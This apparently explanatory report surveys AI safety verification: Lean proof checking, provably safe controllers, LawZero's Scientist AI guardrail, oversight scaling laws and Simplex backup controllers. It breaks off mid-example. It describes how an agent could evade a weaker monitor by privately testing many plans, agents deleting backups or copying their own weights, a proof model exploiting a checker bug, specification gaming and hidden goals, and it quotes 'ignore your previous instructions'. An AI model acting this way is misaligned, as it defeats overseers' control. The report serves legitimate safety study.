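To find out without help whether 8,051 is prime, someone might divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first prime to divide it exactly would be the 23rd, 83. But if they are told that 8,051 is 83 × 97, they need only one multiplication to know that it isn't prime.

The pair of factors is a certificate. Anyone can check it by multiplying, without having to trust whoever supplied it or know how they found it. A false certificate, such as 83 × 96, fails at once because the product is 7,968.

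The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. If a 40-digit number is the product of two 20-digit primes, the same search takes more than 10^17 divisions, while a person can still do the multiplication on a sheet of paper. Better search methods narrow the gap but don't close it.

Proof checkers extend this idea to almost any mathematical claim. In Lean, a widely used one, an author writes a statement and a proof in a formal language. Any software, including frontier models, may help find the proof, and nobody has to trust that software. A small program called the *kernel* checks the finished proof and accepts a step only if one of its rules allows it. Specialists can read the entire kernel and write independent versions of it.

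The kernel doesn't need to understand the subject. It checks a proof from a superhuman model the same way it checks one from a student, and an invalid step is invalid however clever the model is. The kernel also has no aims of its own, so it can't collude with the model, which is one of the failure modes that Dung and Mai worry about.

A checker can also make an unreliable system useful. Suppose a model finds a valid proof half the time. If its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 99.9%, and the checker would reject the failures. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may get stuck in the same place every time, but failed attempts waste only computing time.

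For a gatekeeper, the certificate would have to cover infinitely many situations. Take a controller that keeps a tank near a target temperature. Every minute it removes a fifth of any deviation, while the surroundings push the temperature up or down by at most 1 degree:

next deviation = 0.8 × current deviation + disturbance, with the disturbance between −1 and 1

The claim is that a tank that starts within 5 degrees of the target stays within 5 degrees for ever. The certificate is the range from −5 to 5. The check uses the worst case, in which the deviation is already 5 and the disturbance is 1. The next deviation is 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, which is still in the range, and the same holds on the cold side. A tank inside the range is therefore still inside it a minute later, so it can never leave. No number of simulated runs could establish that. A range of 4 degrees would fail the check, since 0.8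 × 4 + 1 = 4.2.

For a neural network that controls a power grid, the safe range is a complicated shape in many dimensions, and a person is unlikely to find it by hand. Ammann's thesis proposes training another neural network to represent the shape, then using a small trusted program to check it. Checking takes more computation as the controller grows, and frontier models are far larger than the controllers researchers have verified this way. The gatekeeper idea is therefore much more practical for a specialised controller than for a chatbot.

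### What Lean checked in 2026

Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model, tested this division of labour on a large scale in September 2026 by translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Andrew Wiles's proof, completed with Richard Taylor's help, is 129 pages long, and the Lean version has 13 million lines. Claude wrote it in 11 days with limited human guidance, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026), although people had expected the work to take years. Nobody needs to read all 13 million lines, because Lean checks the proof.

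That theorem was already known, but in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules of the proof passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.

Later that month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 operations. Faster methods had brought the exponent down to about 2.37 by 2024, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. OpenAI's proof shows that it is exactly 9/4. An earlier result in October gave a method that reaches 9/4, and the new proof adds the lower bound, which rules out any smaller exponent.

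Maier (2026) examined the formal statement in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The statement covers programs that can add, subtract and multiply, starting from the matrix entries and any constants. Each operation counts as one unit. A program is correct only if its outputs equal the matrix product as exact algebraic formulas, so being right for some particular numbers is not enough. The exponent is the greatest lower bound of the growth rates such programs can achieve. The theorem states that this exponent equals 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system in which the usual rules of arithmetic and division hold.

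The written paper extends the result in two ways that Lean did not check. It allows programs to use division, and it gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every matrix size. Allowing division makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite fields can avoid division without raising the exponent. The minimum for every matrix size is a separate claim, and readers have to rely on the paper for it.

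*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof by Go Check Yourself, a website that audits formal mathematics. The proof has 257,771 lines outside Lean's standard library. It passed checks by two kernels and used only the three axioms that Lean proofs normally assume.

Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five Pages Against a Century of Research"), reported that Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December, in a five-page paper credited to Claude. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. A bounded linear operator moves the points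 of such a space without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor. A subspace is a flat slice through the origin. It is closed if it includes its own limit points, and invariant if the operator never moves one of its points out of it.

Claude constructed a bounded linear operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the origin alone and the whole space. The main formal statement is that such an operator exists on the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. A more general version covers every complex Hilbert space that is infinite-dimensional and separable, which means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point.

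*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three kernels accepted the proof, which again used only the three standard axioms. If the machine-checked theorem is correct, two 2023 papers arguing that every such operator has an invariant subspace must be wrong.

OpenAI's other results show why formal proof checking matters. In October the company withdrew three AI-generated papers in algebraic geometry, none of which had been checked in Lean, after somebody found a sign error.

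### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker's kernel verifies only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so people have to judge whether that statement is the one they care about.

The invariant subspace problem shows how small the difference can be. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a wider class than Hilbert spaces that have lengths but needn't have angles. If Anthropic's file had used "Banach" instead of "Hilbert", the kernel would have accepted a correct proof of an old result. Go Check Yourself therefore traced every term in the statement back to its definition. As a test, it also deleted the word "closed". The altered claim is false, because combining a point with its successive images under the operator gives a small invariant subspace that isn't closed, and Lean rejected the proof for it.

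This kind of audit is feasible because the statements are short. A mathematician can read the definition of the matrix exponent in minutes and ignore the 257,771 lines of proof. A specification for a power grid is much longer, since it includes a model of the grid. Ammann recognises in the thesis that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, and ARIA spends some of its money on tools that help people review them.

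A proof can be valid and still rest on a bad assumption. The proof about the tank assumes that the window is closed. If somebody leaves it open and the disturbance rises to 1.5 degrees, the temperature can drift up to 7.5 degrees from the target.

The same problem has affected real software. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's private data. A proof that assumes the processor keeps programs apart gives no protection against these flaws, even if a proof checker has verified it.

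An AI system that gains from passing a check may find gaps in a specification faster than the people who wrote it. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Dalrymple's limit on harm has a gap of this kind on its own. A controller that always does nothing meets it perfectly, because the limit counts only people who are harmed but would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The plan therefore called for specifications of task success as well as safety. A less obvious gap would be harder to close. If the definition of harm covered injuries but not damage to hospital equipment, and the model didn't connect that equipment to any patient, a controller could save money by cutting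 power to the hospital at dangerous moments.

Shared failures can also come back at this point. The kernel's mistakes are unrelated to a language model's, but if the same model writes both the software and its specification, one misunderstanding can shape both, and the kernel will still accept the proof. Having a different model write the specification helps less than one would hope, because language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

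A low risk of harm from each system can still add up across many systems. If 10,000 independent deployments each carried the full one-in-10,000 risk, there would be a 63% chance of harm in at least one.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. A serious bug would let somebody prove a false statement, and in most logical systems, including Lean's, they could then use it to prove anything.

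Models can find such openings without anyone intending it. In 2025 a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek learned through reinforcement learning to exploit a bug in one version of Lean. The bug was outside the kernel and hid the usual warning about unfinished proofs. Listing the axioms used in each proof would have revealed the exploit, because Lean records the placeholder for a missing step as an extra axiom.

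Auditors now guard against both kinds of bug. Go Check Yourself checked the invariant subspace proof with three kernels: Lean's official one, one written in the programming language Rust and one written in Lean. It also searched for placeholders and extra axioms and found none. It then gave the Rust kernel a deliberately incomplete list of permitted axioms to check that the kernel could reject a proof.

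Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to multiply the three kernels' failure rates together. The kernels all implement the same logic, and their programmers may make mistakes in the same difficult parts. The kernels also rely on the same library of definitions, so a wrong definition would pass all three. Still, if a proof exploits a coding error in one kernel, the others are unlikely to contain the same error, and a proof checker has little code in which such errors can occur.

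In mathematics, a wrong or misleading statement is a much greater danger than a faulty kernel, and this is even more true of a power grid.

### Harms that nobody can state formally

The best-known critic of provably safe AI is Andrew Dickson, whose essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* appeared in 2024. Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most feared AI disasters would happen in the physical world. Biology has no complete set of rules for calculating what a new molecule will do in a human body. Supporters of provable safety had suggested machines that would make DNA only after checking a proof that it was harmless. Dickson replied that nobody could write the model such a proof requires.

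Even a perfect set of rules wouldn't be enough, because a prediction also depends on the state of the world at the start. Nobody can measure that starting state in enough detail for a human body, let alone a society. Dickson also expected AI to arrive too late to help much with these problems.

Dalrymple's plan contains a partial answer. A safety proof doesn't need an exact prediction, only limits that the truth stays within. The tank's certificate relied on the disturbance never exceeding 1 degree, and nobody had to know its value at any given moment. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language in which an engineer could give a range without saying which values in it are likely. Engineers already do something similar when they design bridges with a margin for loads they can't predict.

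The answer works when someone can give a range that is safe and narrow enough to be useful. For a molecule that might cause a pandemic, the range someone can honestly give may run from harmless to catastrophic, and the checker would then have to reject nearly everything.

Ammann's thesis adds monitoring while the system runs. If measurements stop fitting the model, software raises an alarm, and a simpler backup controller can take over. For the tank, a sensor would show that the disturbance had passed 1 degree, and the operators would know that the guarantee no longer applied. This is a good reply for slow systems with reliable sensors, but a poor one when the disaster is the first sign of trouble.

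AI made proofs far easier to obtain in 2026, but this only partly weakens Dickson's case. Dickson's doubts were about models and measurements of the world, which new theorems don't provide. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity fits the criticism well, although the agency gives other reasons for it. A model of software, unlike a model of an epidemic, can be nearly complete because people design computers to follow exact rules.

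Many of the harms people fear from frontier models are even harder to state formally than an epidemic. No existing definition would let a proof checker decide whether a conversation contains manipulation, or whether an AI's research advice contains subtle sabotage. Whatever checks for harms like these has to make a judgement, and proponents of Scientist AI intend it for that role.

Developers can address some of these harms indirectly. They can specify that a program in a sealed part of a computer can't send data to the network, even though they can't specify that a model has good intentions. The seL4 microkernel shows that such a property can be proved. The proof would hold even for a hostile model, provided that the hardware behaves as assumed, but it wouldn't stop the model from persuading somebody to open the connection.

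## Scientist AI: a non-agentic predictor as a check on agents

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that would give honest estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm. It would cover harms that a proof checker can't detect, such as manipulation and sabotage. LawZero hopes these estimates could show when to stop an AI agent, even one much better than Scientist AI at getting things done.

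### What Canada and Germany are paying for

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with US$30 million, and two months later it had more than US$35 million, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). By then the Gates Foundation had given it a grant of undisclosed size for safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025).

Public funding took longer. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that Canada had promised support before LawZero could say how much money it wanted.

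On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million for a new form of advanced AI (LawZero, 2026). Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, described the full sum as secured, but "up to" means the total could be lower. LawZero will use the money to enlarge its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Neither Riehl nor Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported how the two countries would divide the cost or what LawZero must achieve to receive the full amount.

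In a statement that Riehl quoted, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that investing in work like Scientist AI was strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and ensuring that the next generation of AI would be safe. These two aims could conflict. Independence from American companies requires a capable general-purpose model, but a good guard that can do little else might be enough to protect against dangerous agents.

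C$300 million is about US$215 million at C$1.40 to the US dollar. That is one and a half times the budget of Germany's whole Next Frontier AI Challenge, and it is for a single organisation. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every two days in the third quarter of 2026. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it also has some computing donated by the chip company NVIDIA, and that it plans to use this to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI.

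### From text to probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a Scientist AI with one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, both tracking their uncertainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) develops this into a more detailed design with a mathematical argument for its safety.

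Proponents of Scientist AI blame the risk on the standard way of training models. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then rewards it for the effect its answers have on people. Together these could give a model goals that nobody intended and that its answers don't reveal. Scientist AI is designed to remove both causes.

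The first step is to rewrite the training data. A sentence counts as a fact only if it reports a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proved statement. Every other sentence is rewritten as a record of who made the claim and when. A flat-Earth web page, for example, becomes a true statement about what its publisher wrote. The system can then learn from the page without treating its claims as true or learning to write like it.

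Next, LawZero would train a neural network called the *Predictor*. It receives a context x and a statement y, and returns the probability that y is true given x. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that results from starting with a wide range of possible explanations, favouring simple ones, and reweighting each according to how well it accounts for the data:

probability of a theory given the data = (prior probability of the theory × probability of the data if the theory is true) / overall probability of the data

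Nobody can compute this exactly for theories of the whole world, so the Predictor only approximates it.

A second trained component, the *Explainer*, suggests unobserved statements that might help answer a question. If somebody claimed x, the suggestions must include "x is true". The Predictor assigns probabilities to the suggestions, and the system can average its answer over several sets of them. People can read the suggested statements, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect than if the system gave only a single number.

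Finally, ordinary code called the *Scaffold* decides what to do with the answer. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the chance of a harm that the designers have specified. It compares the odds of harm (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) with and without the release:

increase in risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

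If the increase reaches a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the output. This is the guardrail.

### One action through the pipeline

Suppose an AI agent runs a town's water treatment plant and asks to switch off the alarm on a chlorine sensor, writing that the sensor is faulty. The designers have defined harm as more than 100 people falling ill from the water within a month. All the numbers below are invented.

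The agent's message enters the system as "the agent wrote that the sensor is faulty". The Explainer must then generate "the sensor is faulty" as a possible explanation, and might add "the chlorine pump is failing" or "the agent is trying to avoid interruptions".

Sensors of this type are faulty 5% of the time. When one is faulty the agent reports it 90% of the time, but this agent also blames a working sensor in half of all alarms. The probability that the sensor really is faulty is therefore

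(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) = about 9%.

If the same message had come from a technician who wrongly blames a working sensor only 2% of the time, the answer would be about 70%. A system that stored only the sentence "the sensor is faulty" could not distinguish the two cases.

Now suppose that switching off the alarm carries a 0.4% chance of harm if the sensor works and 0.01% if it is faulty, while leaving the alarm on carries a 0.01% chance in either case. Averaged over both cases, the agent's request would raise the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.37%, an increase of 3.6 on the guardrail's scale. With a threshold of 1, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 2.7, the Scaffold refuses. It would also refuse the technician's request, for which the increase is 2.5. If a laboratory test made it 99% certain that the sensor was faulty, the increase would be 0.33 and the Scaffold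 would agree.

On this scale, an action that raised the chance of harm from 20% to 35% would score only 0.77 and pass, although it would cause far more expected harm than the one the Scaffold refused. Designers can lower the threshold, but the guardrail then refuses many actions whose risks are tiny in absolute terms. A town already in an emergency would need a different rule. Bengio and colleagues recognise a related limit in their rule, which assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice.

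Small increases can also add up. If 20 actions each score 0.2 and their effects combine, the odds of harm rise about 55-fold without any one action reaching the threshold. The safety argument therefore needs a limit on the total risk of a deployment as well as on the risk of each action. Bengio and colleagues leave open how a real system would divide that total limit among its decisions.

### Predicting consequences without preferring any

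A guardrail has to predict what its own answers will cause. The danger is that a system trained to predict accurately might learn to give answers that make the world more predictable.

A forecast of whether a bank will collapse can affect the outcome. If the system announces a 2% chance, customers stay calm and the bank very probably survives, but if it announces 95%, they withdraw their money and the bank very probably fails. Either forecast could therefore be accurate. Developers who rewarded the system for accurate published forecasts might teach it to announce whichever disaster it could most reliably bring about.

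Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of reward. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and its developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after release. They may add those events to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. When two forecasts would both come true, the Scaffold chooses between them by rules that people have written and can audit, such as preferring the less harmful one.

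They call this property *consequence invariance* and define it as a symmetry under swaps of possible futures that are equally likely under the system's prior. If two Predictors differ only by such a swap, a consequence-invariant training process treats them the same way, so it can't favour the one that leads to a particular future.

In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the Predictor's announced forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. A Predictor that treats up and down as mirror images can't push the number towards 10 from both sides, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10. But it could still hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real situation has, which the paper does not analyse.

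### The safety bound

Removing the reward for consequences doesn't guarantee that the Predictor is harmless. Training might produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount, as judged by the ideal Bayesian posterior. Their main theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

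The definition of R groups all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. If C were a million instead, the bound would be 100% and the theorem would give no protection.

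The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't claim to prove.

The argument about R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, Scientist AI guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 dangerous turns in each user's conversations. For this harm to occur, the guard would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be 10^−20,000.

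Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This caution is necessary because a neural network applies what it has learned to many similar cases, so one misconception, such as that a user who writes calmly is not at risk, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in 100 had that misconception, the dangerous share would be 1%. The Knight and Leveson experiment showed how misleading an assumption of independence can be.

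The argument about C is that training has no signal pointing towards harm, so it would concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. This is reasonable when the danger is an elaborate secret plan. It is less reassuring when the danger comes from a simple misconception, because training may favour simple patterns for reasons unrelated to harm.

The full safety case depends on several conditions:

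- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, including the low levels that training reaches.
- Training doesn't greatly increase their share.
- Developers don't reward or select Predictors for the consequences of their answers.
- Nobody has designed the prior or chosen the data to steer the system towards harm.
- A system that used the exact posterior would itself stay within the limit on total risk.

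Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors with similar losses, which would refute the claim that R is small if they found many but could not confirm it. Sampling networks with random weights would help little, because they are almost never as accurate as trained ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from physics for estimating how common rare states are.

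### Honest mistakes and untested premises

The theorem covers hidden goals inside the Predictor but not mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. If nothing in the data suggested that a new chemical was poisonous, even the ideal posterior would probably underestimate the danger, and the guardrail could let an agent put the chemical in the water. The theorem also doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor, adversarial inputs, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agents built on one.

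These exclusions matter if Scientist AI is used as a guard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) quotes the organization's head of research and development calling it the "ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. The theorem gives a reason to think that the guard wouldn't secretly side with the agent, but its ability to notice what the agent was doing would depend on its accuracy.

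The case for accuracy rests on separate premises, including that the best explanations of what people write usually involve facts about the world, and that the Predictor's interpretation of a statement matches what its users mean. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the training data consists of claims, so the Predictor seldom gets direct confirmation that something is true. "The sensor is faulty" might then come to mean something closer to "people would say that the sensor is faulty", in which case the Predictor would again be imitating people.

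Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to settle on the true meaning because one fact can explain many separate claims, measurements and contradictions at once. They propose testing this by comparing the Predictor's answers to "x is true" and "somebody said x", and by checking that its answers stay the same when the wording is paraphrased or translated. These are good tests for claims that people can verify, but they are harder to apply to an agent's intentions, which nobody can observe directly.

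A network might also hold beliefs that it can't or doesn't express in words. Requiring it to reason through readable statements helps, but Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem.

The design is also incomplete. The paper sets requirements for turning raw text into claims and facts but gives no finished algorithm, and it reports no trained Scientist AI. It cites a 2022 program by Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of Bayesian training, but that program worked on small causal diagrams, a far narrower domain than all human knowledge. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions, but so far the case for Scientist AI is theoretical.

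### Four jobs that need different amounts of capability

One of several uses that LawZero and its supporters propose for Scientist AI is as a guardrail that would examine another AI system's actions, answers and history and block what looked harmful. It would have to predict consequences well enough to detect danger, but would not have to write the agent's software or design its experiments.

As a research aid, Scientist AI would suggest hypotheses and estimate their probabilities in fields such as medicine and climate science. It would compete with frontier models that have already proved famous conjectures, and most researchers would choose whichever system gave them better ideas. A weaker system could still be useful as a second opinion if its probabilities were more trustworthy. For example, a laboratory deciding which of 50 drug candidates to test first would benefit from trustworthy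 probabilities even if another system had suggested all 50.

The third use is as a route to safe advanced AI, which LawZero describes as a current research direction. The Scaffold could act as an agent by repeatedly querying the Predictor about what various actions would achieve, then choosing one that met a goal and passed the guardrail. This system would have to be nearly as capable as a frontier agent before anybody used it instead. In an easier version, Scientist AI only helps people investigate how to build safe agents, which requires no more capability than other kinds of research aid.

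The most demanding use is as a rival general-purpose model, which "sovereign AI capacity" suggests. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough Predictor could do whatever a language model can, in principle with the same architecture, data and computing power. For any unfinished text, it could give the probability of the statement "the next word is *water*", and do the same for every other word. They describe this ability as a requirement for a future system and haven't tested it.

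Cost is the main obstacle. The Predictor described in the paper doesn't start from the weights of an existing language model, so LawZero would have to pay for its own pretraining. If LawZero spent the entire C$300 million on one run, at the chip prices and speeds used earlier for the German teams, it would get about 10^26 operations. That is roughly a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, and LawZero would have no money left for staff, experiments or converting the data.

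LawZero nevertheless says that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", while Dung and Mai judge that Scientist AI carries a high safety tax. Both could be right, because training the Predictor to be more accurate should also make it more honest within LawZero's design, but it could still cost much more than an ordinary model of the same ability.

### Can a weaker system judge a stronger one?

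A guard that is less capable than the agent it checks may not understand the agent's work well enough to judge it. If an agent proposes a 10,000-line change to a bank's software, the guard may be unable to tell a clever improvement from a backdoor. This problem will arise more often as agents become more capable.

The usual reply is that judging can be easier than doing. A weak chess player can still see that someone has knocked over the board, and many harmful actions are similarly crude. An agent that tries to delete a company's backups or copy its own weights to an outside server needs stopping whatever its reasons, and a modest system could learn to recognise both actions.

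Scientist AI's second defence is that it can refuse when it is uncertain. If the guard can't tell what the 10,000 lines do, its estimate of the risk should be high, and the Scaffold will withhold the change. A weak but well-calibrated guard would then delay its users more than endanger them. But as agents improve, they will produce more work that the guard can't understand, and refusing that work will bring back the safety tax that a checker was supposed to avoid. A bank whose guard rejects most of its agent's best work will look for another guard.

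The defence also depends on the guard signalling uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues show that confident mistakes should become rare across the questions the system ordinarily receives, if training converges as they assume. But an agent trying to get past the guard asks unusual questions. If the guard is confidently wrong about one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that picked a plan at random would almost always fail. If the agent could privately test 3,000 different plans against a copy of the guard, it would have about a 95% chance of finding one that worked. The program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go player, exploited a rare blind spot in a similar way.

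Operators can make such a search harder by keeping copies of the guard away from the agent and by investigating repeated refusals. Converting text into claims should also help. If an agent writes "ignore your previous instructions", the Predictor receives a record that the agent wrote those words, which is evidence about the agent and not an instruction to the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, and they leave the full problem of hostile inputs to later work.

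### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far behind an overseer can be. They treated oversight as a contest between a guard and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rated both on the Elo scale, which chess players use. In an evenly balanced game, the weaker player's chance of winning is

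1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400)).

This gives 50% for equal players, 24% for a gap of 200 points, 9% for 400 and 1% for 800.

Greater general ability may help an overseer more than the model it oversees, or the reverse. To test this, Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games, and fitted curves relating each model's skill in a game to its general ability. In Mafia, players try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a simulated conflict, the guard must catch a model working against it.

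They also considered a chain of guards, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, up to the system people are worried about. Each guard faces a smaller capability gap, but every guard must succeed. Suppose the guard's role gave it an advantage worth 400 points. A single guard would succeed half the time against a system 400 points stronger. With two steps of 200 points, each guard would succeed 76% of the time, so both would succeed 58% of the time. Four steps of 100 points would lower that to 52%, because there are more chances to fail.

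Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to estimate how often the best chain would succeed against a system 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap widens, so if a guard doesn't improve while frontier models do, it will become less reliable in all four games. It can trail the frontier, but only by a limited amount that depends on the task. Debate tolerates a much larger gap than the search for hidden flaws in code. This is a concern because companies give agents the most freedom in software.

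The percentages are not forecasts for Scientist AI. The guards were ordinary language models, not trained to produce calibrated estimates of harm, and a real guard could also block any action it couldn't interpret. But a real agent may act thousands of times a day, so even a guard that stops each harmful attempt with 99% probability might not be enough.

The fitted curves also level off at both ends. Below a certain level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, and above a higher level, more ability makes no difference. Proof checking is an extreme case of the upper plateau, because a cleverer prover can't fool a correct checker. The most promising jobs for a lagging guard are therefore those where moderate ability is enough, such as spotting an attempt to disable a monitor. A lagging guard would be a poor choice for reviewing original research in biology.

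### Whether the guard would fail independently

Scientist AI would still be a neural network, possibly with the same architecture as a language model, and it would learn from much the same text. It would differ in the form of its data and in its training objective. LawZero isn't relying on a change of architecture, and the evidence from Go programs and language models gives little reason to expect independence from such a change.

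LawZero cares most about preventing hidden goals. If frontier models acquire these goals by imitating people and being rewarded for outcomes, Scientist AI lacks the suspected causes because it does neither. Its failures should then be independent of those of the agents it checks, but this holds only as far as the diagnosis is correct. If hidden goals can arise in any network that becomes good enough at modelling a world full of agents, Scientist AI could develop them too.

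The case is much weaker for gaps in knowledge. Recording a popular falsehood as 10,000 separate claims lets the system model why people make them, and it might infer that they copied each other. But it still needs some evidence against the falsehood, such as a conflicting measurement. Without it, the guard and the agent will probably make the same mistake, which could be serious for new dangers that nobody has written about.

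Two practical decisions could also reduce the guard's independence. The first is which software to use to separate facts from claims, since people can't label trillions of words by hand. If LawZero used a frontier language model, that model's errors could enter the guard's training data. The second is whether to retrain an existing language model with the new objective. Bengio and colleagues suggest this as an experiment, and it would cost much less than training from scratch. But the guard would start with any drives the original model had already learned, so good results from the experiment wouldn't show that the cheaper version was safe to use.

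### Who would install it

Canada and Germany are paying for research and computers, but their funding doesn't oblige any AI company to adopt the result. A government could require AI agents used in hospitals or power grids to have a guard, or refuse to buy agents without one.

Companies that installed the guard would have to accept delays and extra computing costs. Suppose the Explainer suggests 20 sets of five statements for each question. For each set, the Predictor would evaluate the five statements and then the question. It would do this once for releasing the action and once for withholding it, for a total of 240 evaluations per action. A company might pay for this before an agent transfers a million dollars, but not before it opens a file. An agent could then do harm through a series of small steps that nobody had thought worth checking.

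Developers can already use a second language model to monitor an agent, which costs less than Scientist AI and gives the guard abilities close to the agent's own. LawZero would have to show that its guard catches dangerous actions that these monitors miss, and it could do so long before its system could compete with them at other tasks. A direct test would give both kinds of monitor the same harmful and harmless actions, allow each the same number of false alarms, and count the harmful actions that only Scientist AI caught.

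Even if a law required the guard, its designers would still have to specify which harms count and how much extra risk is acceptable, and the mathematics works for any choice. A company that set its own threshold could satisfy the law with a guard that almost never blocked an action. Regulators would therefore have to set the threshold or inspect it. If they required every company to use the same guard, one blind spot could let the same harmful action through everywhere.

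## Backup flight controllers: a simpler system to fall back on

Aircraft engineers can use a complex control system without fully trusting it or judging whether each command is wise. They keep a simpler system ready and make sure it could always take over in time. Sha (2001) described the general method, called the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is more robust, because a team that writes three complex programs can put only a third as much effort into each. Sha proposed relying instead on one program simple enough to verify.

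Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with the task of sorting a list. Engineers can prove that bubble sort, a slow method, is correct, but suppose they can't prove that a faster program is. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. They then check whether the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final answer is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

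Flying is harder, because a computer often can't tell whether a single rudder command is correct. Sha's solution was to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the complex controller's command. If not, a decision module rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise, the module allows the command, even though it might be wrong.

### The recovery region

A state of the aircraft is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a smaller set, R:

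R = admissible states from which the simple controller keeps the aircraft inside R for ever.

R is smaller because moving things have momentum. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

In *Certified Control* (2021), the switch happens at the boundary of this recovery region. The switch also needs a margin because a computer checks the state only at intervals. The complex controller may continue only if every state it could reach before the next check is still in R.

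Here is an example with invented numbers. A self-driving car is heading for a wall at 20 metres a second. The backup can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs

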